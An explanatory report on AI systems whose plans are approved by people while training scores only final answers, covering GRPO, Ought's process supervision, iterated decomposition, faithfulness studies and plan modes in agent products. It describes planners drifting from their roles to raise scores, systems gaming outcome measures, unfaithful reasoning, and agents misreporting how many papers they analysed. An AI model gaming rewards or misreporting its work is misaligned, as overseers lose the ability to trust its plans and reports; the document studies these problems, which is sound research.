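# AI systems whose plans are approved and whose answers are graded

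## How a system can be judged on its plan and on its answer

Many systems that run on large language models (programs that learn from text to predict and write it) divide a task among several parts, called modules. One module writes a plan and another carries it out; others may search, check or summarise. A module is usually a language model with its own instructions, and two modules may share one model. A decomposition is the way the system splits the task, together with the order in which it does and combines the pieces.

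Designers split a task into planned pieces so that a person can read the plan before anything happens, check one piece at a time, and give the easy pieces to a cheaper model. Scoring tends to ignore the plan, because benchmarks and much of today's training grade only the final answer. A system can therefore have an approved plan and a score that does not depend on it. The main question here is whether the plan keeps its meaning under those conditions.

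### A question in two steps

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of questions built by chaining single-fact questions. One example is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The first link is "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma), and the second is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).

In a planner–executor system, the planner receives the whole question and writes the subquestions, and the executor answers them. Finding Sam Nujoma is the executor's job, so the planner writes "Who succeeded #1?", and the system replaces "#1" with the executor's first answer. The planner prompt in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) gives this instruction with an example about Mount Everest. It labels "What is the population of #1?" as good and "What is the population of Nepal?" as bad, because the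 second contains an answer that the executor should have found.

Feedback can enter at five points:

1. The instructions. A designer decides that the planner writes two to four subquestions and uses placeholders.
2. The plan. Someone reads the two subquestions before the executor starts.
3. The intermediate answer. Someone checks that the first subquestion produced Sam Nujoma.
4. The executor's conduct. Someone checks that it answered the subquestions it received, from the evidence it received.
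5. The final answer. Someone, or a string-matching script, checks for Hifikepunye Pohamba.

A correct result at the fifth point of a plan is weaker evidence about the other four than it looks. Trivedi and colleagues show why with a small calculation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Taking all $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and two steps, that is 0.81, so a shortcut that works 85% of the time succeeds more often than taking both steps. They therefore discarded questions where a strong trained model could still answer a later step after they had masked the earlier answer. A masked question like "Who succeeded somebody?" has too many possible answers for a model to answer reliably without the earlier step.

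That filter stops a system from skipping a step, but it doesn't restrict which module takes the step. A planner with access to the source passages can find Sam Nujoma's name itself and write it into the second subquestion without changing the final answer.

### Process and outcome supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome supervision as feedback on the final result, and process supervision as feedback on each step, including the last. For the Namibia question, outcome supervision gives a single mark for "Hifikepunye Pohamba", while process supervision also marks the subquestions and the answer "Sam Nujoma". *Factored Cognition*, a tutorial from the research organisation Ought, sets a stricter condition for a process-based system, which is that people must be able to understand the decomposition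 itself as well as supervise the steps directly.

These are the ends of a range, and the number of scores a system receives doesn't determine where it falls. Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model (a model that scores text), both of which score every step of a solution to a school maths problem. For one kind, each step was labelled by whether the whole solution ended in the right answer. For the other, human annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, and every step before it counted as correct. Feedback on every step can therefore still be outcome supervision, as can feedback from a person who grades a step by how things turned out. Mixed designs are also common. For example, WebGPT, a question-answering system, learned its search queries from ratings of final answers, and Ought places it in the middle of the range.

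The two kinds of feedback can produce similar scores but reasoning of different quality. In the 2022 experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a model trained on final-answer correctness got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with a *correct* answer, annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% for the model trained on answers and 11.4% for the imitator. The annotators disagreed a lot (the ranges were 7.9% to 31.7% and 4.8% to 18.0%), so this comparison is suggestive at best, and the models are far behind current ones. The lasting contribution is the practice of measuring both answers and reasoning. Uesato and colleagues also expected maths to be a favourable case for feedback on answers, since a wrong step usually spoils the answer, whereas in other domains an undesirable step may help. One example of such a step is a planner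 writing the answer into a subquestion.

### Three moments at which someone can judge the structure

At *design time*, the designer writes the roles, the prompts and the order of work, and approves them for all future questions at once. Often the designer approves only an instruction to split questions, and the planner decides how to split a particular one, such as the Namibia question.

*Plan approval* happens while the system runs. The planner writes its subquestions, a person or a supervising model accepts, edits or rejects them, and only then does the executor start. An advantage is that the reviewer judges one concrete plan. But approval doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the next plan is as likely to be flawed as this one. The reviewer also sees only the text of the plan, which can mislead. For example, a hurried reviewer might prefer "Who succeeded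 Sam Nujoma?" to "Who succeeded #1?" because it reads like a clearer question.

With *approval as a training signal*, the judgement does alter the weights. In the version *MONA* (2025) describes, each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training optimises each step for that sum alone and passes back no reward from later steps. A planner trained this way is rewarded when the overseer thinks its subquestions are useful, whether or not the executor later finds Pohamba. *MONA* argues that such a system has no incentive to learn an opaque multi-step strategy, because the strategy would bring no extra approval. The drawback is that training can only reward foresight that the overseer has, so a good plan that looks odd to the overseer scores badly.

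Developers can combine these methods. In the combination most important to the rest of this report, a person gives approval at design time or before execution, and developers then train the model on final answers alone. This training changes the model's weights, so the person's approval applied to the model's behaviour before the change.

### Learning from one score at the end

In reinforcement learning from a terminal reward, the system attempts a question several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A checker gives each rollout one score, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text in the higher-scoring rollouts more probable.

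For two modules, write $x$ for the question, $d$ for the planner's decomposition, $y$ for everything the executor writes, and $R(y)$ for the score. The planner $\pi_P$ has weights $\theta_P$ and the executor $\pi_E$ has weights $\theta_E$. Both serve one objective, the expected score:

$$J(\theta_P,\theta_E)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi_P(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E(\cdot\mid x,d)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

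*JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) uses this objective for a pair of models that plan and perform tasks on websites. *JoMoHa* (2026) uses an objective of the same form for an "Engineer" module, which proposes the harness (the scaffolding around a model), and a "Solver" that works inside it.

The probability of a whole rollout is $\pi_P(d\mid x)\,\pi_E(y\mid x,d)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to one module's weights removes the other module's term. What remains is the policy gradient:

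$$\nabla_{\theta_P}J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log\pi_P(d\mid x)\big]$$

$$\nabla_{\theta_E}J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_{\theta_E}\log\pi_E(y\mid x,d)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla\log\pi$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more likely, and the score, which is the same for both modules, sets how far to move them. Where the modules share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, as in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), the two terms add.

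Raw scores make a noisy signal, since every success pushes equally hard whether the question was easy or difficult. The standard repair subtracts a baseline $b$ from $R$. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the text in question, because probabilities always sum to 1 and so the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, typically of similar size, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second model and uses the average score of $G$ attempts at the same question:

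$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

The original also divides by the group's standard deviation. The advantage, $A_i$, replaces $R$ in the gradient. If one of four attempts at the Namibia question succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *CoRPO* (2025) criticises GRPO for this reliance on comparing an attempt with other attempts at the same question, without an absolute standard.

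A careful reader will notice that the group average includes the attempt it judges, so it does depend on that attempt. Mondal and Wang show that this is harmless. They sample $K$ plans, run each $M$ times, and let $S_i$ be the average score of plan $i$. Then

$$S_i-\bar S=\frac{K-1}{K}\big(S_i-\bar S_{-i}\big)$$

where $\bar S_{-i}$ is the average over the *other* plans. The usual formula is therefore a legitimate one, scaled by a constant. Division by the standard deviation breaks the exact equality, and they leave it out in their experiments.

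Process supervision fits into the same algorithm, with only the multiplier changed. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a reward model scores every reasoning step, and the advantage of each token (a word or piece of a word) is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. An early step therefore still gets credit for later ones, and *MONA* prevents this.

### Where the roles went

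The two gradients don't measure whether $d$ is a decomposition. They use the plan's probability as a string of text and a score that depends on the answer. Suppose the planner samples two plans for the Namibia question, and a weak executor tries each four times. It succeeds twice with the plan that asks "Who succeeded #1?" and all four times with the plan that asks "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The plans' average scores are 0.5 and 1.0 and the group average is 0.75, so their advantages are −0.25 and +0.25. The update therefore makes the second plan more likely, even though it breaks the planner's instructions.

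The prompt that states the role is part of the input, so strictly one should write $\pi_P(d\mid x,s)$, where $s$ is the role prompt. But conditioning on $s$ does not stop training from changing what the model writes in response to the same prompt, and no term in the objective penalizes the change.

The full form of GRPO includes one restraint, a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference copy of the model. If the reference copy stayed within its role, the penalty helps a little. But it also penalizes useful changes, such as a shift to better subquestions, and developers usually give it a small weight (*DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04).

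Crediting each module for its own contribution does not solve the problem either. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, point out that a shared score rewards a module that did nothing, or did harm, whenever the other module still gets the answer right. They train a "Thinker" that reasons and a "Solver" that answers, and they credit the Thinker with the joint score minus the score the Solver gets alone. A Thinker that adds nothing earns zero. But this rule would give the leaking planner full credit for doing the executor's job, since the weak executor fails alone and succeeds when given the name.

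None of this proves that training erodes roles. The gradient does not take roles into account, so if plans with placeholders succeed as often as plans that leak, training does not systematically favor leaking. The pressure to leak grows with the gap in success between the two kinds of plan, so it is stronger when the executor is weaker or the planner has more access to the evidence. The size of that gap in real systems is an empirical question. Cao and colleagues report that roles did drift in two small systems.

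### Four designs and the disputes between them

The designs that the following sections compare differ in who writes the split and in what a score on final answers can change.

| Design | Who splits the Namibia question | When someone judges the split | What scores on answers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompositions written by people | The designer, in fixed steps | At design time | Nothing in the split |
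| Model plans that someone approves | The planner, afresh each time | Before the executor starts | Nothing, unless training follows |
| Planners trained on task success | The planner, as training has shaped it | At design time, for the roles only | The planner's weights, and so its plans |
| Structures learned from results | A search or training procedure | Afterwards, if at all | The split, the roles and the modules themselves |

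Much of the disagreement depends on four factual questions. The first is whether roles survive training on answers. If they do, it is safe enough to approve a structure once and then train the system, and outcome rewards need not be kept away from the structure, as some people want. The second is whether executors follow their plans, since approving a plan means little if the executor ignores it. The third is whether the structure makes answers more accurate. Advocates of trained planners mostly argue that it does, while advocates of written decompositions can accept some loss of accuracy in return for work that people can inspect. The fourth is whether developers can protect a structure while they reward results, and how many correct answers they would lose by doing so.

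How much a user should care also depends on the task. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Someone who can check the answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" in a reference book loses little if the planner cheated. The same cheating does more harm when nobody can check the answer and the plan is the only reason to trust it.

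## The case for decompositions written by people

In the early 2020s, the non-profit Ought argued that people should write or approve the way a system splits a task, and that scores on final answers should not change how it does so. Ought used this idea to build Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and answers questions about them. Ought's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, now run Elicit as a company.

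The case starts from factored cognition, which Ought defines as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. Ought calls a program that describes such a breakdown a recipe. Because the tasks are mostly independent, a supervisor can judge one without following the whole job. For example, anyone with a reference book can check an answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" without knowing why the system needed it.

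A person doesn't have to write every split. Stuhlmüller and Byun allow the system to split tasks as it goes, because splitting a task is itself a task that people can demonstrate and give feedback on. They require that someone judge the split by whether it is a sound way to do the work, not only by whether it raised a score.

### Why supervise the steps

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) begins its argument with tasks whose results nobody can observe in time. Results to train on are plentiful for keeping people watching videos, persuading someone in a short conversation or designing a toxic molecule, but expensive or impossible to get for policy decisions or forecasts of a vaccine's effects over decades. The paper argues that if developers can train only on results, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose breaking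 a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and correct each one.

People already trust some work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its parts, and they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. Stuhlmüller and Byun sketch a recipe of this kind for someone wondering whether to take iron supplements:

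1. Clarify the question: which kind of iron, and for what benefit?
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard the studies that fail, and combine the rest into an answer.
5. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

They admit this process is far from great. But a person can check every step of it today, whereas the effect of the supplements on one person's health may never become clear.

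The argument assumes that judgements can be divided into pieces that a person can check, but some may not be. Even when they can, correct pieces can still combine into a wrong answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a measurement of this second problem by Press and colleagues, who found that when a model had answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. That was in 2022, with much weaker models, but it shows that combining the answers needs supervision too.

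Their other reason is that systems can game measures of results. A rating or a sensor reading doesn't fully distinguish things that seem good from things that are good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect more and more optimisation to go into raising such measures as systems become more capable. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise one, some system will eventually do it. A system might avoid this failure if it is built from components whose roles people understand, and each component is chosen because there is a good argument that it fills its role.

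This protection covers the connections between components but not what happens inside them. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that every neural network is outcome-based on the inside, since training sets each weight to whatever makes the whole network work. A model can also learn to produce steps that merely look good to the person rating them. Still, supervising steps can remove the reward for effects beyond the step, as *MONA* does. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* recounts that the writer Holden Karnofsky adopted the term, citing Ought's essay, and credited the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano, before the name MONA existed.

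### Designs that fit some parts to results

Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to mix the two kinds of supervision. They describe three mixed designs, which differ in how much they rely on results.

In the search engine, people define how an ideal judge would evaluate a page. They split "Is this result trustworthy?" into subquestions such as "Is the author an expert in this field?" and train a network to answer each. Users' ratings set only the weights a tiny network uses to combine the answers, so they can change how much expertise counts but not what the expertise module measures.

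The question-answering design has separate networks for writing search queries, extracting relevant passages and summarising long answers. In the fully process-based version, each network learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own job. In the mixed version, which WebGPT uses, the query writer learns from ratings of final answers instead. This leaves much more to outcome-based training than using a search engine does, because the query writer does much of a planner's work. Its queries could earn high ratings for reasons nobody approved, such as turning up sources that readers find persuasive.

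The business adviser imitates decisions that looked good to a human supervisor *before* anyone knew how they would turn out, and the supervisor has AI tools for evaluating the options thoroughly. Results are used at the end, when an opaque predictor of long-term metrics chooses among several actions that look about equally good. The predictor can choose badly among them, but it can't bring back an action that the supervisor rejected. This approach can fail when an action causes harm that the supervisor doesn't foresee and the metrics don't capture.

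### MuZero and the two attractors

A system can keep named components and still lose their meaning. Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate this with MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules. It has three networks:

- The representation network turns observations into an internal state.
- The dynamics network takes a state and an action and produces the next state.
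- The prediction network takes a state and produces its estimated value and a distribution over next moves.

MuZero's developers trained its three networks together, to maximise reward and to be consistent with one another. The networks only have to be useful for choosing good moves when chained together. The internal state doesn't have to correspond to a board position that a person could recognise, even though the dynamics network looks like a model of how the game works.

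Ought's founders generalise from this to a claim about where AI development tends to go. They call a way of building systems an attractor if it is hard to leave once people have adopted it. They argue that outcome-based training is an attractor because training all the parts together can almost always do better on any single metric. A team starts with a meaningful decomposition, tracks an overall score and adjusts every part to raise it. In their words, this "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can interpret a component in isolation.

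The claim is that developers will face strong pressure to train for global metrics, and that the parts of their models will lose their roles when developers give in. MuZero supports the second prediction only in part, since it shows only that components trained together *need not* keep an interpretable role. It was also trained from scratch, whereas a language model given a role prompt starts with an ordinary understanding of what "write subquestions" means. Cao and colleagues tested the second prediction on such language models in 2026, and a later section covers their results.

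Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that process-based design could be an attractor too. They imagined a system in which one component proposes changes and explains why. It might propose adjusting some weights because this would raise a metric, at the cost of making the system less modular. A second component weighs the costs and benefits and rejects the change because it would break the rule that every component has a role that makes sense independently of the global objective. They acknowledged that this pull is much narrower than the pull of outcomes. It works only within an individual system, and it assumes a fairly bright line between components with clear roles and those without.

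Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the essay, doubted even this narrow version. He agreed that an evaluator that enforced the rule would work, but asked why the people who maintain a system would add one when they face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. He thought process-based systems had a better chance for economic reasons. For a robotic arm, a developer could join a general vision network to a general action network through a shared representation of objects, which would be cheaper than training one network for each arm because many products would share the training costs. Another commenter replied that maintainers have their own reason not to optimise only for the outcome, since a system tuned to an outcome on its training data may misbehave when conditions change.

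The reply gives maintainers a reason to want insight into the process, but not a reason to refuse every change that reduces it. Vendrov's economic argument has a similar gap, because a shared module can be cheap and reusable without being interpretable. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun thought process-based systems were ahead, mainly because most software used little machine learning. But they noted that end-to-end systems had already replaced structured ones in vision and language processing.

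### Iterated decomposition

Ought's practical response was to make written decompositions easier to improve. Reppert and colleagues, all at Ought, expected outcome-based training to overtake process supervision on performance unless developers had better tools. Their method, iterated decomposition, is a loop:

1. The developer writes a minimal decomposition. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, for example, one step finds the most relevant paragraph and the next step answers from that paragraph.
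2. The developer runs it on test papers that have gold answers, which are answers that people have already written and checked.
3. The developer, or a language model, scores the results.
4. For each failure, the developer opens the trace, a record of every call with its inputs and outputs, and finds the step that went wrong. Ought built an open-source viewer for this, called ICE.
5. The developer repairs that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its prompt, and then repeats the loop from step 2.

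In the placebo task, for example, the baseline was the two-step method that Elicit used at the time. It misclassified 14 trials, all of which had a placebo. In each case, the search step had missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly. The developers therefore wrote a decomposition with two branches. One listed the trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments) and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. The other checked each paragraph separately for evidence of a placebo and combined the results.

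Their second task was to identify the experiments a paper reported, the arms of each, and how well participants followed the treatment. The third used QASPER, a set of questions about natural language processing papers, to test whether a decomposition developed for medicine would transfer. Accuracy on held-out test sets changed as follows.

| Question | Baseline | After iteration | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
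| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments did the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| What were the trial arms? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| Did participants adhere to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| QASPER questions | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The gains are large, though the samples are small, the baseline was simple, and further splitting was not the main cause of every gain. For the second task, the best version kept the baseline's two steps, selecting paragraphs and then answering, but did each better. It selected paragraphs by measuring how unlikely the model found the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" after reading each one, and its answering prompt included example answers written by experts. When Reppert and colleagues combined the improved selection with a step that discarded redundant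 paragraphs, accuracy rose from 55% to 60% on experiments but fell from 78% to 70% on arms and from 61% to 54% on adherence. Much of the decomposition's benefit was therefore that it let the developers see which of two simple steps was failing.

### How results still reach the structure

Iterated decomposition doesn't use scores to adjust any weights, but the scores still influence the structure through the developer. Reppert and colleagues are open about this in an appendix that separates the things people mean by "process" and "supervision". They describe how a reasoning process can vary:

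- Its steps may or may not be causally necessary for the answer.
- It may serve to bring in more context, to call tools or to apply several lines of reasoning.
- A developer, a user or the model may decide how the steps fit together.
- The purpose may be to raise performance, to follow an ideal way of reasoning or to make the reasoning easier to supervise.

Supervision varies too. A supervisor may check steps to repair the decomposition, to catch errors while the system runs, to decide whether to trust an answer, or to create a training signal. The supervisor may be the developer, the user or a model, and may or may not know the correct answer. In Ought's case studies, the supervisor was the developer, the goal was to improve the decomposition, and the correct answer was always available.

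That last condition is the opposite of the situation that motivated the 2022 essay. A developer who knows the right answers changes whichever step seems to be lowering the score, which is a slow and legible form of training on outcomes. Unlike in gradient training, a person can see what each change does and refuse it. The developers did this with a classifier fine-tuned to recognise relevant paragraphs. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on that step from 72% to 94%, but they considered the classifier less interpretable and thought it needed more data, so the final system used a prompted model that performed about as well.

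But developers work on what affects the score, so a step can stay broken if the final answers are right. The improvement in placebo classification came almost entirely from the branch that asked questions about each paragraph. The branch about trial arms contributed next to nothing. Whenever it tentatively found a placebo arm, the next step concluded that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, and the branch returned "Unclear". In Ought's published example, a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, the placebo came in an identically labelled bottle. The step still answered that participants could tell the difference, but the system's final answer was correct.

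### Are modular systems easier to reason about?

Vendrov's second objection was to the idea that people can understand a large decomposition. If he knew what outcome and environment a machine-learning system had been optimised for, he thought he could probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable system made of thousands of lines of human-written code. Both kinds can fail badly on inputs chosen by an adversary, but he argued that developers can probably generate such inputs automatically for the learned system and guard against them. He concluded that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome than to refine complicated processes. No one in the discussion thread replied directly to this objection.

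The placebo program is evidence for both sides. One of its two branches was idle even though the program was small and its developers had designed every step to make sense, which supports Vendrov. But the developers discovered this by reading the trace, and a single network that answered correctly would have left no equivalent record. A keyword search, which needs no language model, classified 94% of the trials correctly but described only 10% of the placebos correctly. Classification, the easy half of the task, therefore did not need the decomposition, and the developers knew this because they had compared the two methods.

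Vendrov's proposal to spend effort on specifying outcomes also assumes that there is an outcome to specify. It is therefore a strong reply to the safety argument for process supervision where good measures exist, but a weak reply to the argument about thirty-year forecasts. He also compared a learned system with ordinary code, whereas the components of Ought's recipes are language models, so a recipe has some of the unpredictability of both. A recipe's advantage depends on people reading its traces, which becomes harder as programs grow to thousands of calls.

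### Does splitting a question make the reasoning more honest?

Readable steps are useful for supervision only if they produce the answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when it reflects how the model actually reached its conclusion. A model can write a persuasive chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning before an answer) and then give an answer it would have given anyway. Reppert and colleagues noted that separate model calls help, because if a call can solve the task only by using the earlier reasoning, that reasoning must be part of the cause of its answer.

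Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), working mostly at Anthropic, tested a version of this idea in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, using a model that shared its base with Claude 1.3. In the first kind, the model wrote and answered subquestions in a single context. In the second, factored decomposition, it wrote a list of subquestions and answered each in a fresh context that didn't contain the original question. It then filled the answers into the remaining subquestions and repeated the process until it had enough information. A final call gave the model the original question and all the subanswers.

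| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition was about four points less accurate than chain of thought, but it still beat prompting with examples and no reasoning, which scored 79.7%. The tests with planted mistakes show that its final answers depended much more on the written steps than chain of thought's did. That dependence also means that a real mistake in a step does more damage.

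The row about suggestions separates the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of isolation. Subquestions answered in a single context did worse than ordinary chain of thought, so the format gave no protection. The protection came from withholding the original question, with its suggestion, from the calls that answered the subquestions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested another bias by arranging every example in the prompt so that the correct choice was "A". This changed accuracy by less than three points for each of the three methods, so it showed no clear difference between them. They had no direct access to the model's true reasoning, and they tested only one model.

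This result is now historical, but later researchers have returned to the method. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) re-implemented factored decomposition on two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma 4. Using questions designed to elicit social stereotypes, they measured the correlation between the factors credited in an explanation and the factors that actually changed the answer, where 1 is a perfect match. Decomposition raised the correlation from 0.780 to 0.825, from 0.733 to 0.781 and from 0.622 to 0.717, but the intervals overlapped heavily. They also measured whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. On that measure, decomposition helped slightly on the Qwen models and hurt on Gemma.

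Answering subquestions in isolated contexts can't remove every hidden influence, because the model still receives the whole question when it chooses the subquestions. Suppose a user asks who succeeded Namibia's first president and adds, "I think it was Hage Geingob." The call that answers subquestions never receives this remark, but the planner does, and it might write "Did Hage Geingob succeed Sam Nujoma?" The suggestion then enters the isolated context as part of an ordinary-looking subquestion.

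Luo and colleagues counted the factors that strongly affected the larger Qwen model's answers but that its explanations seldom credited. The unmodified model had 12, and decomposition didn't reduce the number. Their own method, which deletes from the question anything the first explanation didn't credit and then asks again, reduced it to 6. Using both methods together gave the best correlations on the Qwen models, 0.890 and 0.843, which suggests that decomposition is still useful but needs limits on what the planner can see.

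### Elicit in 2025 and 2026

Elicit itself has moved away from decompositions that people write in full. Its earlier systematic-review product ran a fixed sequence of searching, summarising, screening, extracting and writing. In December 2025 Elicit launched a more flexible platform in beta, where agents run the workflows, because a fixed review of academic papers wasn't enough for jobs such as comparing products across regulatory filings. The founders said in a 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, that they had started rebuilding in about March or April 2025 and that the central problem was to keep the process systematic without losing the flexibility of newer models.

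They built a small programming language. An agent writes a program in it that directs calls to other agents, for example "screen all these papers, then extract data from all of them", and the software runs the program as written. Byun says this lets Elicit apply the same process to item 5 and to item 9,999. Stuhlmüller illustrated the need with an informal experiment. His team asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology of a type of cancer drug, and then asked how many they had analysed. Models replied that they had not done all 100. He blames training that rewards outputs which look right to someone who doesn't check. This is an anecdote from a competitor and includes no counts, but a program with an explicit loop over the 100 papers would prevent the failure it describes.

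People at Elicit therefore now write the set of available reasoning steps, and a model combines them into a plan for each question. In the previous section's table, this moves the product towards model-written plans. The software guarantees that each step runs, but not that the agent chose sensible steps or that each call produced a good result. Stuhlmüller also says that the underlying models are all trained on outcomes, and he considers the choice between checking outputs and checking process still open.

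Elicit has kept Ought's practice of measuring individual steps through the redesign. In May 2026 it reported its own figures of 95% recall in search, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full texts and 96% for extracting data, across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of systematic medical reviews. If the first three were all recall rates with independent errors, about 91% of relevant papers would get through search and both rounds of screening. Separate scores can therefore make the whole pipeline look better than it is, but developers can still see from them that search loses more papers than screening.

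Elicit built BioDecisionBench to test reasoning about decisions without a known answer. Its 2026 Research Agent gives advice on questions such as how to design drug trials, and its developers found existing benchmarks inadequate because most covered narrow tasks or graded only final answers. BioDecisionBench measures how many of a decision's key considerations the advice covers. The developers report 76.7% for Elicit and 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting. No one outside the company appears in this comparison, and the benchmark grades the reasoning the agent presents, which may differ from the reasoning that led to its advice.

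## The case for approving a model's plan before it acts

Elicit gave up fixed workflows because no single sequence of steps suits every question. Many developers of AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor) have had the same problem. They usually have the model write a plan for the task and ask the user to approve it before it acts. The designer then doesn't have to foresee the task, and the user only has to read the steps instead of writing them.

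The case depends on two claims, that the model knows enough about the task to plan it and that a plan is short enough for a person to check. Microsoft Research's Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype in which a person and a team of agents plan and carry out tasks together, gives some support to the second claim. Its median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks its developers used.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give four reasons for planning with the user:

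- A request may be ambiguous, and a plan exposes the misunderstanding early. Correcting it then costs much less than correcting it after a run of minutes or hours.
- The user may know something the model doesn't. Someone who asks for a charger for a Surface laptop has made a clear request, and searching Amazon is a reasonable plan. But a user who believes that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that one step.
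- In some fields the user is simply a better planner than the model.
- A user who has read the plan can watch the work less closely.

People are the best authority on what they want and what they know, so the arguments about ambiguity and prior knowledge are strong. The evidence that people can judge whether a plan will work is weaker.

### From draft to approval in three systems

Google's Gemini Deep Research browses the web and writes a report on a question the user enters. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, Gemini first writes a research plan, and the user clicks either "Edit plan" or "Start research". The report then usually takes five to ten minutes.

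Gemini's developers had it draft a plan instead of asking clarifying questions. Aarush Selvan and Mukund Sridhar of Google DeepMind explained why in *The Inventors of Deep Research*, a February 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast. "Tell me about batteries" might be a request for recent innovations or for one kind of battery chemistry, and people new to a subject often don't know what to ask for. A draft plan teaches them a little about the topic and invites corrections. *How Deep Research Works* (Sridhar and Selvan, 2025) compares this to a good analyst explaining the approach before starting.

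They called the accepted plan a "contract", but it covers topics and leaves the individual searches open. Once the user clicks start, the model needs no further approval to decide which parts to explore in parallel or to choose later searches based on what earlier ones found. In their example, a comparison of American and European rules on milk and meat, the model might find a list of additives in Europe and then check the American regulator's position on each. In the early 2025 version, the user also couldn't edit the plan while the research was running.

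Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, the model reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. The software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan, unless the user started the session with permission checks bypassed. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work without routine prompts, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and say what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Approval ends plan mode, so the user has to switch it back on to get a new plan later.

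xAI's coding agent works in much the same way, except that it can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends the mode for unclear requirements and large restructurings, and recommends skipping it for obvious bug fixes.

Magentic-UI goes further than the other systems, because it asks again when the plan changes:

1. The Orchestrator, which directs the other agents, asks a question if the request is unclear.
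2. It drafts a plan in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For a request to make a spreadsheet of recent papers, a browsing agent finds the papers and a coding agent writes the file.
3. The user edits the steps directly, sends a message asking for changes or requests a new plan. This repeats until the user accepts.
4. As the work proceeds, the Orchestrator keeps a "progress ledger", which records whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change.
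5. If the plan needs to change, the Orchestrator returns to planning and seeks the user's approval for the new version.

The fifth step matters because new information often makes an approved plan obsolete. But the step works only when the Orchestrator recognises that it needs a new plan, so an agent that departs from the plan without noticing won't trigger it. A later section covers how often agents do that.

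The form of the plan is also a compromise between readability and flexibility. Mozannar and colleagues write plans as lists of plain sentences, which people can read and edit easily. They note that a Python program would be far more flexible but harder for users to understand. Elicit's plans are closer to programs.

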